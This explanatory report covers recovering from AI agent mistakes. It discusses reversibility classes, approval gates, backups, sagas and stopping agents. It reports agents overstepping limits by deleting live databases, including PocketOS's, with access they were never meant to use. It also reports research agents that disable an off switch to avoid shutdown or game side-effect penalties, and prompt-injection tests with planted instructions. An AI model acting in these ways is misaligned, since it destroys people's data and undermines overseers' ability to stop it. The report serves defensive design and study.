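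The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show what the researchers disclosed or which rules applied, so it isn't enough to determine who is right. A developer has good reason to control some information, since transcripts of a break-in may contain attack methods and passwords that still work. But even justified dismissals can make other employees more cautious with evaluators if they don't know what they're allowed to share.

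SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who speaks to one therefore depends largely on the agreement between the evaluator and the company for protection. That agreement could name the staff who may answer questions, list the few kinds of information they must withhold, and let the evaluator publicly report that someone refused to answer.

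## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

An action record helps engineers repair the agent's mistakes, but some mistakes can't be repaired. The firm therefore also has to sort the agent's possible actions in advance and keep it from taking the worst ones on its own.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi base their classes on three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, the power to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An action can meet one condition and fail another. For example, if the log holds a customer's old details but only a database administrator may write them back, the agent has the record but can't restore it without help.

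| Class | Test | Example for the maintenance agent | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Search the database for duplicates | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Correct an internal note after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Add a working table to the database, where deleting it may leave a small trace | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
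| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deploy a new sign-up form | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | Email 4,000 customers | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Replacing the sign-up form belongs in R3 even if the firm has kept the old code. If the new form turns customers away, someone has to restore the old one and work out who was affected.

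Merging two customers' accounts is harder to classify. If the firm has saved full copies of both accounts, the merge is in R1 until one customer logs in and sees the other's invoices. After that, the third condition fails, and restoring the copies can't change that. The firm could keep merges in R1 for longer by hiding them from the website until someone has checked them.

When an action has several effects, the most serious one sets its class. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications. If a merge automatically sends the customer a short notice, they classify the merge only by whether the agent can restore the accounts. A more cautious firm might count these notifications too, which would put many more actions in R4.

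The classes also don't reflect how much harm an action does. Wrongly crediting one account and wrongly crediting a thousand are both classed as compensable. The classes are also based on how tools are meant to work, so they don't account for a bug in a merge tool.

### How the gate uses the classes

A gate is software that checks each tool call before it runs. For the maintenance agent, it could work as follows:

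1. The gate looks up the tool and the details of the call, because one tool can do things in different classes. Previewing an edit is R0, for example, but making it is not. If the gate doesn't recognise the call, it assigns R4.
2. If the call is in R1 only because of a saved copy, the gate waits for confirmation that the copy exists. If the copying fails, the call goes back to its higher class.
3. Calls in R0 and R1 run. Calls in R2 need approval unless they fit the budget, and calls in R3 and R4 always need it.

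The gate should put a call in a lower class only when there is positive evidence that it belongs there. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may still call a function that changes data. A saved copy doesn't lower the class of an email to customers, because restoring the copy can't unsend the email.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar gate that holds reversible changes in a temporary buffer, where software can still discard them. Irreversible calls go to a person or to a written policy that the agent can't reach. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate blocks the call.

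### Evidence about the labels

A gate with wrong labels will let dangerous calls through. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0 and, of the 203 that change something, 115 in R4.

Tools that use this protocol can carry their makers' own annotations, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations into their classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own labels for 118. One reason is that the annotations can't express compensation, so they never produce R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. An agent relying on the annotations would skip approval for 20 tools that require it under the labels, and request it for 41 that don't.

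This comparison doesn't show which set of labels is right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance, and the only human review was weak. Sufi rated 148 of the tools and matched the existing label for 75. For 139 of the 148, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

When Sufi disagreed with a label, his rating was higher in 67 cases and lower in six. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. A wrong R1 label does the most damage because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample. A firm can therefore use the published labels to find tools that need approval, but should test its own undo procedure before exempting any tool that changes data.

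One of Waghmare and Sufi's own experiments supports this caution. They had assigned R1 to a command that saves a set of code changes, because the command has a documented undo. When they ran that undo during an unfinished merge of two versions of the code, it restored the files but not the record of the merge.

### A ratio for tools and a score for plans

*Revisable by Design* uses four classes: actions that change nothing, exactly reversible actions, compensable actions and irreversible actions. From these it calculates a reversibility ratio for a task:

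ρ = (tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

Suppose the maintenance agent has five tools: search, read, edit with a saved copy, email and deploy. The first three count towards the ratio, so ρ = 3/5 = 0.6. If the firm adds five more search tools, the ratio rises to 8/10 = 0.8, although the agent can do as much damage as before.

The ratio also ignores how often the agent uses each tool. According to *Revisable by Design*, a run of n steps should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, or 160 for a 400-step run with a ratio of 0.6. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that made 399 searches and sent one email would have taken one such action.

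The two systems classify email differently. In *Revisable by Design*, a sent email is compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. The difference comes from their purposes. *Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their instructions during a run, and a correction may be enough to satisfy the new instructions. Its classification doesn't depend on whether an outsider has already seen the change, which is essential if the email contained private data.

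The paper's more useful result is that better planning can't remove the work of correcting an action after the agent has taken it. If the agent has sent an email that conflicts with the new instructions, even a perfect model has to send a correction. The firm can avoid this only by changing the tools or postponing the action, for example by having the agent wait to email customers until an engineer has checked the merges.

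Labels can also save work when instructions change. In tests with simulated tools, one agent used them to find the first action that conflicted with the new instructions and undid its work only from there. It scored 3.07 out of 5 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting over scored 3.17 but discarded 11.41 steps.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score plans instead of counting tools. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed and gives each entry a confidence weight, w, of up to 1. Each step then gets a score:

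| Kind of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | w |
| Reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensable | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible, or affects the outside world | 0 |

A plan's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to merge two accounts with copies saved, which scores 0.99, and then credit a customer's account, which has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The credit scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. This is the lower of the two scores, so the plan runs. If the agent adds a step that sends an email, the plan's score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks it.

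Under the five classes, the credit would be in R2, so the agent would need a person's approval or a budget. With a loss of 0.3, POLAR would score the credit 0.665 and block it, but a person could still approve it under R2. POLAR also gives a thousand credits the same score as one, because its score depends only on the weakest step.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks it rose for four models, by 0.11 to 0.18. In the shop tasks it fell for five, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges in the shop tasks, though customers may have been entitled to them.

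Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses. Their airline rules contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised task scores by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiments therefore don't show that analysing reversibility works better than refusing almost everything. Task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

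### Measuring lost options

All of these methods depend on someone labelling the tools correctly. Researchers in reinforcement learning had earlier looked for a way to calculate what an action puts out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

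R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is below 1, slower routes count for less. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

They then compare the current state, s, with a baseline state, b, across all possible states:

d(s; b) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

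Relative reachability, d, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. The agent's reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose two customer accounts can be in three states, and γ = 1. An entry of 1 means the agent can get from the state on the left to the state at the top.

| | Separate | Merged, with copies | Merged, no copies |
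|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged, with copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged, no copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is two separate accounts. Merging with copies keeps all three states reachable, so d = 0. Merging without copies makes two of them unreachable, so d = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If a merge earns 1 point and β = 3, the agent gets 1 − 0 = 1 for merging with copies and 1 − 2 = −1 for merging without them. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent will merge, but only with copies.

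Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call this approach attainable utility preservation. For an action a in state s, the penalty is:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on side goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

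R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

R is now the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE is usually the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing.

Suppose the side goals are billing customers separately and keeping the database small, and that doing nothing gives values of 6 and 4. Merging without copies changes them to 1 and 5, so the penalty is 5 + 1 = 6 and the scale is 10. With a task reward of 1 and λ = 2, the agent gets 1 − 2 × 6/10 = −0.2. If merging with copies gives values of 5.5 and 4.5, the penalty is 1 and the agent gets 1 − 2 × 1/10 = 0.8.

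The penalty counts the gain on the second goal as well as the loss on the first. Turner and colleagues include gains because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't, for example, discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, which improves its prospects on almost every goal when it is about to be shut down. In their tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalised for any change left it alone. A version that compared only the next step also disabled the switch, because it missed the later shutdown.

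The side goals don't have to resemble what people want. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent damage, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals.

### Choosing the baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can reward bad behavior. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. If a customer permanently closes an account while the maintenance agent is running, the original state can't be restored and the agent is penalized. The agent can avoid the penalty by stopping the customer. Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it.

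Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. If a customer was going to close an account anyway, the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline keeps penalising useful changes for as long as they last. An agent rewarded for rescuing a record that is due for deletion can collect the reward and then delete the record itself to end the penalty. In the simulated version, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed.

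Both research groups therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the record and gains nothing by deleting it afterwards. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both avoided the two failures in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. The comparison has to include later outcomes, though, or it will miss delayed effects such as newly deployed code that deletes records next week.

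It also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. A method that compares outcomes with that crash would not penalize spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a database update may leave the data unusable.

These methods worked in tiny worlds where software could examine every state. A database with only 300 yes-or-no fields has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, too many to examine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from other models or simple checks.

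### Reversible steps that combine into irreversible ones

Suppose the firm has two backups of its old customer records. Deleting either one alone is reversible, because the agent can recreate it from the other. A gate that relies on a label fixed in advance will allow both deletions, and the records will be lost. Relative reachability would penalise the second deletion heavily, because that deletion makes every state containing the old records unreachable. A gate can also catch the second deletion by counting the remaining backups before each one.

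Small costs also add up. A $5 credit is easy to absorb, but 4,000 of them cost $20,000. A budget for compensable actions therefore has to cover the whole run, or all the agents working on the task.

Reading data and then sending it out is a more dangerous combination. Waghmare and Sufi's gate includes a session guard that, once an agent has read data, assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the firm has approved the destination. Such calls can include fetching a web page, because an agent could leak a customer's details by putting them in the web address.

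Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. In 949 of the runs, the test's designers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the responsible action in 29. The guard would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for every write.

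All 11 extra cases depend on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the guard covered only 18 cases. The extra protection added hardly any approvals in this test, since both rules needed about 1.57 per harmless run. But we can't tell from the recordings whether a person would have refused the request, or what the agent would have tried next.

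The guard would probably burden the maintenance agent more. Nearly all of its runs begin by reading customer data, after which every call that could send data out would need approval or an approved destination.

### Approval fatigue

An approval request protects the firm only if someone reads it properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

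The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests, but most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

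An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%. This is a strong argument against relying on a tired person to catch what a classifier misses.

The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful at work than in the test to match the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

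People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of the plan rejections may have been about preference rather than danger, but they show that users were at least considering the plans.

Asking for approval less often should therefore help, though how much a firm can cut back depends on the agent's job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a 400-call run would need about three approvals. In Waghmare and Sufi's harmless runs, many of them customer service tasks, the session guard required approval for about 22% of calls, which would be 87 approvals in a run of the same length. The 0.8% figure also probably understates the risk, because Anthropic judged each call separately and couldn't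 see how calls combined.

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Relying on interruptions is a reasonable way to supervise edits that can be undone. It doesn't work for emails, because the agent may already have sent them by the time someone interrupts.

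For the maintenance agent, the firm could let searches and recoverable edits run, have a classifier screen everything else, and require human approval only for a few large decisions. An engineer would approve the batch of 4,000 emails once, after seeing the text, the number of recipients and a sample of the names. The firm can also test its approvers the way Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request and counting how many approve it.

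## Building and testing the means of recovery

Approvers and classifiers will let some bad actions through, so the firm also needs ways to recover from them. It has to build these before the agent starts work, because it can't back up a record that the agent has already overwritten.

### Five ways to recover

This table runs roughly from the strongest mechanism to the weakest.

| Mechanism | What the firm must store | Who can trigger recovery | When it expires |
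|---|---|---|---|
| Working on a copy | A duplicate of the database or code | Anyone who can discard the duplicate | When someone applies the changes to the live system |
| Delayed commitment | The pending action and its release time | Anyone who may cancel queued actions | When the delay ends |
| Snapshot | The full state at one moment, out of the agent's reach | Whoever can read the snapshot and write to the live system | When the firm deletes the snapshot |
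| Database transaction | The old values, which the database keeps itself | The program that opened the transaction | When the program commits the changes |
| Compensating actions | What each step did, and an action that offsets it | Whoever has permission for each offsetting action | When an outside limit passes, such as a refund deadline |

When the agent works on a copy, an engineer can compare the copy with the live database before applying anything. If the work is bad, the engineer can delete the copy without affecting customers. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, offers something similar for changes to a customer's project, which Abdelwahab calls "staged changes". The customer can review them and discard them one by one before they take effect. A copy becomes outdated as customers keep using the live system, so working on a copy suits short jobs best.

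Delayed commitment means the system accepts an action but waits before carrying it out. For example, an email sits in a queue, or a deleted account disappears from view while its data stays on disk. This helps only if someone checks the action before the delay ends.

A snapshot lets the agent change the live system immediately, and the firm can restore the earlier state later. The longer the firm waits, the more legitimate work has accumulated since the snapshot.

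A database transaction groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. Until the program commits the changes, other users normally don't see them and a rollback command can cancel them. Rolling back is cleaner than restoring a snapshot, but a transaction usually stays open for only seconds because it can block other people's edits. An agent may not be able to roll back at all. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each change before returning a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

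Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for tasks that run too long for one transaction. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe how it works. The designer splits the task into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. Each short transaction commits as soon as it finishes. If T₄ fails, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

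The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

### One failed task

Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to remove duplicate customers and prevent new ones. The agent saves the old records and code, then takes four steps:

1. It changes the database's schema, or structure, by adding a column for dates of birth.
2. It edits 3,000 records to put addresses in a standard format.
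3. It emails 200 customers to tell them that they share an address with another account, which it will close.
4. It deploys a new sign-up form, which asks for a date of birth and rejects anyone whose address is already on file.

Half an hour later, the engineer discovers that the new format drops apartment numbers. The agent has treated neighbours as duplicates, and the form is rejecting everyone in their building. By then, eight people have signed up through the new form, and customers and staff have changed 60 of the 3,000 records again.

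| Step | Restored | Compensated | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The old form | The firm invites back the people it can identify | People who left without giving their details |
| 200 emails | Nothing | The firm sends 200 corrections | Customers have read the first email and may have acted on it |
| 3,000 edits | 2,940 records exactly, and the agent's part of 45 others | Nothing | 15 records where someone has since changed the address |
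| Schema change | The old structure | Nothing | Eight dates of birth, which someone must first move elsewhere |

The engineer restores the form first, because it would stop working if the date-of-birth column disappeared. It is better to repair the records before sending the corrections, even though strict reverse order would do the opposite, because a customer who logs in after reading the correction should see the right address. Reverse order is only necessary where one step depends on another.

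The firm could have avoided the worst of this. If the emails had waited in a one-hour queue, the engineer would have cancelled all 200. If the agent had edited a copy, a comparison with the original might have revealed the missing apartment numbers. The agent also sent the emails too early in the task. A step that can't be undone should come last, so that any failures in the other steps have time to show up first.

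### Recovering without erasing later work

If the engineer had restored the whole database from a snapshot, the eight new customers and all 60 later changes would have disappeared. Waghmare and Sufi studied this problem using four small text files. An agent edited each file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and then the researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
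|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, so it can separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. If the agent and someone else changed the same line, the merge can't determine which text to keep. In the failed task, a merge would handle the 45 records where someone had changed another field, such as a phone number, and leave the other 15 to a person.

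The same problem appeared in a database test. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's work by deleting the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, but the new row was gone. A test that only compares the result with the starting state would count this as a perfect recovery.

In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the usual undo command removes the latest commit, or saved change. A colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

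Software can avoid these errors by first checking for later changes. In another test, the researchers reversed a database edit only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row when nobody else had changed it and kept the later edit when somebody had. All the edits happened one after another, though, so these experiments don't show what happens if a customer changes a record during the repair.

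### Restoring the agent's memory

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's context and progress through the task. Restoring one doesn't undo anything outside the agent, so the agent may repeat a payment or resend an email.

Suppose the agent refunds a customer $40. The payment company sends the money, but the agent crashes before it receives the confirmation. An engineer restarts it from a checkpoint saved a minute earlier. The agent's context has no record of the refund, so it sends another $40. If the agent makes 30 refunds between checkpoints and crashes just before the next checkpoint, it could repeat all 30 after restarting.

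The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. A payment company that receives two requests with the same key pays only once. The key is less reliable if the model writes it, because the model may write a different one the second time. The surrounding software should instead build the key from the task, such as "duplicate-charge refund for invoice 8841", and store it outside the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi describe a related system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

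Recovery steps need the same protection. The software blog tianpan.co points out that a compensating action can fail and need another attempt. Without a key, the firm could send two refunds for one wrong charge.

The firm also has to find and remove whatever the agent learned from the failed task, because undoing the agent's changes to outside systems doesn't correct its memory. If the agent has stored "ignore apartment numbers" as a lesson, it may damage the addresses again.

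Research on recovery is thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry stored information from one task to the next. It finds that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on controlling or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey covers only research, and not all of it, so it doesn't show how many commercial agents lack rollback.

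### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng applied the saga to groups of language-model agents. Their system, SagaLLM, stores three kinds of information outside the models:

- the data that the agents are working on, with checkpoints
- a log of each operation, with its inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensating action
- a map of which operations depend on which others

When an operation fails, SagaLLM uses its dependency map to decide what to compensate and in what order. In the paper's travel example, when the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and train bookings that depended on the flight. Separate agents with short contexts check the results, because Chang and Geng doubt that a model can reliably check its own work.

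The SagaLLM paper compares its system with four models from 2024 and 2025 on four planning problems. In one, a driver called Pat had to collect friends from an airport before a wedding. At 1:00 p.m. an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat set out for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. GPT-4o made similar mistakes. An unalterable log of completed actions is a sensible remedy, because a model can't work out what to undo without a record of what it has done.

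The evidence that SagaLLM itself works is much weaker. Chang and Geng discussed individual cases and reported no success rates. GPT-o1, one of the ordinary models, also found a workable but less precise plan after the accident. Nobody booked or cancelled anything real, so the experiments didn't test whether compensation works when a hotel refuses a refund.

Kang and colleagues later tested a simplified version of the saga approach on simulated customer service. It raised the average task score in 7 of 18 combinations of model and business and lowered it in the other 11, including all six with the two models that scored highest without it. They warn that their version isn't a faithful copy of SagaLLM. Still, the result suggests that adding compensation rules to an agent can make it perform worse.

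### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for undoing failed attempts. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faulty cloud services. Two agents find and diagnose the fault but can't change anything. A third tries a repair, and a fourth undoes it if it makes matters worse.

To decide whether a repair has helped, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

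The weights, w, reflect how much each problem matters. STRATUS records the state, runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity score. It keeps the changes if severity hasn't risen, and otherwise undoes them in reverse order. In one example, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and severity returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 partway through a repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair.

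This works only if every command can be undone. STRATUS therefore blocks or replaces commands that have no undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one set of tests, compared with 6 for the next best system. The researchers then removed parts of it:

| Version | Problems solved |
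|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 13 |
| Retries, but without undoing the failed attempt first | 3 of 13 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |

Retrying alone solved one extra problem, while undoing before each retry solved six more. This is good evidence that a failed repair makes the next one harder, although 13 problems is a small number. The full system took about 812 seconds and cost about $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the next best.

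STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second set of tests, but this result is less convincing. In eight problems, it relied on the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the affected software. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not clear real faults, and that perfect undo is hard to achieve in practice, especially when a command affects something outside the system.

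Bad data is a further problem for the maintenance agent because it often causes no alert. If the agent removes 3,000 apartment numbers, the website keeps running and severity stays at zero, so a system like STRATUS would keep the change. The firm would have to add its own checks, such as one for a sudden fall in the number of addresses with an apartment number.

Neither system has been shown to work in ordinary business use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that evidence for practices like these comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in live use.

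### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case shows how recovery can fail outside a test. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's account agrees with most of it.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

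The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own conduct can be wrong, but this one fits the facts. Working on a staging copy protects the live data only if the agent has no credential that gives access to both.

Accounts differ about the access token that the agent used. According to Crane, the agent found it in a file unrelated to the job, and PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that Railway did not warn that the token could do more and offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens did exist. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent had found a key for Amazon's cloud service. This is probably a mistake, because the agent sent the delete command, which Crane and Railway both published, to Railway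 with a Railway token.

The accounts of what PocketOS recovered describe different points in time. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume deleted them. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping car rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars.

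According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on April 27, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. By then the rental businesses had been working from the old backup over a weekend, so PocketOS probably had to combine their new entries with the recovered ones, the same problem as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments but on a much larger scale.

The recovery worked because the agent's token couldn't destroy Railway's off-site copies. But PocketOS couldn't restore them itself and didn't know whether Railway could. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on April 13, and a Railway employee told them in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery became public, docrocket-mad asked Railway to check its off-site copies for another lost database, in *accidental DROP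 SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Customers can't rely on a backup if the host decides case by case whether to look for it.

Other firms have recovered less. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work.

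### Testing recovery before it is needed

PocketOS had backups, but a single token could delete them together with the data. The firm with the maintenance agent should therefore put its backups under a separate account whose credential is never on any machine the agent can reach. To test this, an engineer can build a duplicate system, collect every credential the agent could find there and try to delete the backups with each one, which should fail every time. The search has to include forgotten files, because PocketOS hadn't meant to give the agent its token.

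The firm also has to rehearse restoration. PocketOS learned only after the deletion that its newest usable backup was three months old. A monthly drill could go as follows:

1. An engineer restores the latest backup to a separate system, using only the people and credentials that would be available in an emergency.
2. The engineer records how long this takes and how old the newest data is. The firm might allow four hours and one hour respectively.
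3. A colleague changes some records after the backup, and the engineer checks that the repair preserves those changes.
4. The engineer stops the agent immediately after a test payment, restarts it from a checkpoint and checks that it doesn't pay twice.

The firm can also use drills to estimate what share of edits is unrecoverable. Suppose an engineer tries to restore 300 randomly chosen edits and every one succeeds. If 1% of edits were unrecoverable, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The firm can therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

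This calculation is little help in finding flaws that affect every backup at once, such as a lost encryption key. To look for such flaws, the firm should sometimes rehearse losing everything, including its account with the hosting company. If the firm relies on the host's own backups, the contract should state who may request a restoration and how quickly the host must answer.

### The value of waiting

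The firm can wait before sending an email, but no amount of practice will let it recover one it has sent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if better information may arrive, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

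Suppose delaying a batch of emails by an hour costs the firm 1 and has a 5% chance of averting a loss of 100. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the expected net benefit of waiting is 5 − 1 = 4.

Waiting can be the better choice even when sending immediately looks worthwhile. Suppose a correct batch is worth 20 to the firm, a faulty one costs it 100, and 5% of batches are faulty. If the firm checks every batch during the hour and catches every fault, the choices are:

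- Send now: 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14
- Wait an hour: 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18

A firm that only asked whether the emails were worth sending would see a gain of 14 and send them, missing the extra 4 from waiting.

The benefit depends on someone using the hour to check. If the check catches only one fault in five, the chance of averting the loss falls to 1%, and the firm just breaks even on the delay. If nobody checks, the firm loses 1 every time. A longer delay isn't always better. If a second hour would raise the chance of catching a fault by only half a percentage point, the firm would lose another 1 for a benefit worth 0.5.

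Some messages shouldn't wait. If the agent is warning customers that someone has stolen their passwords, an hour's delay could easily cost more than 5.

Waiting is worth much less when the firm can act now and reverse the action later. The firm should therefore let the agent edit backed-up records immediately, and should delay only irreversible actions, such as emails and permanent deletions. Abdelwahab says Railway's version of this rule is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

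## Stopping a running system and withdrawing a model

An engineer who restores 3,000 customer records while the maintenance agent is still running may have to restore them again an hour later. The firm therefore has to stop the agent before repairing anything. Stopping an AI system can mean any of four tasks:

| Task | What it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | Refuse the run's next request for model output or its next tool call | The firm or the model's developer |
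| Stop every copy | Do the same for every run, including ones that other agents started | Whoever has a complete list of runs, or controls something that every run needs |
| Withdraw a deployed model | Cut off all customers and move them to another model or to manual work | The developer |
| Recover weights that have left the developer's hands | Find every copy and make its holder delete it | Nobody alone |

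A developer can independently build the means to stop runs and withdraw a model, but not to recover weights, because recovery depends on people it may not know and can't compel.

### Stopping the maintenance agent

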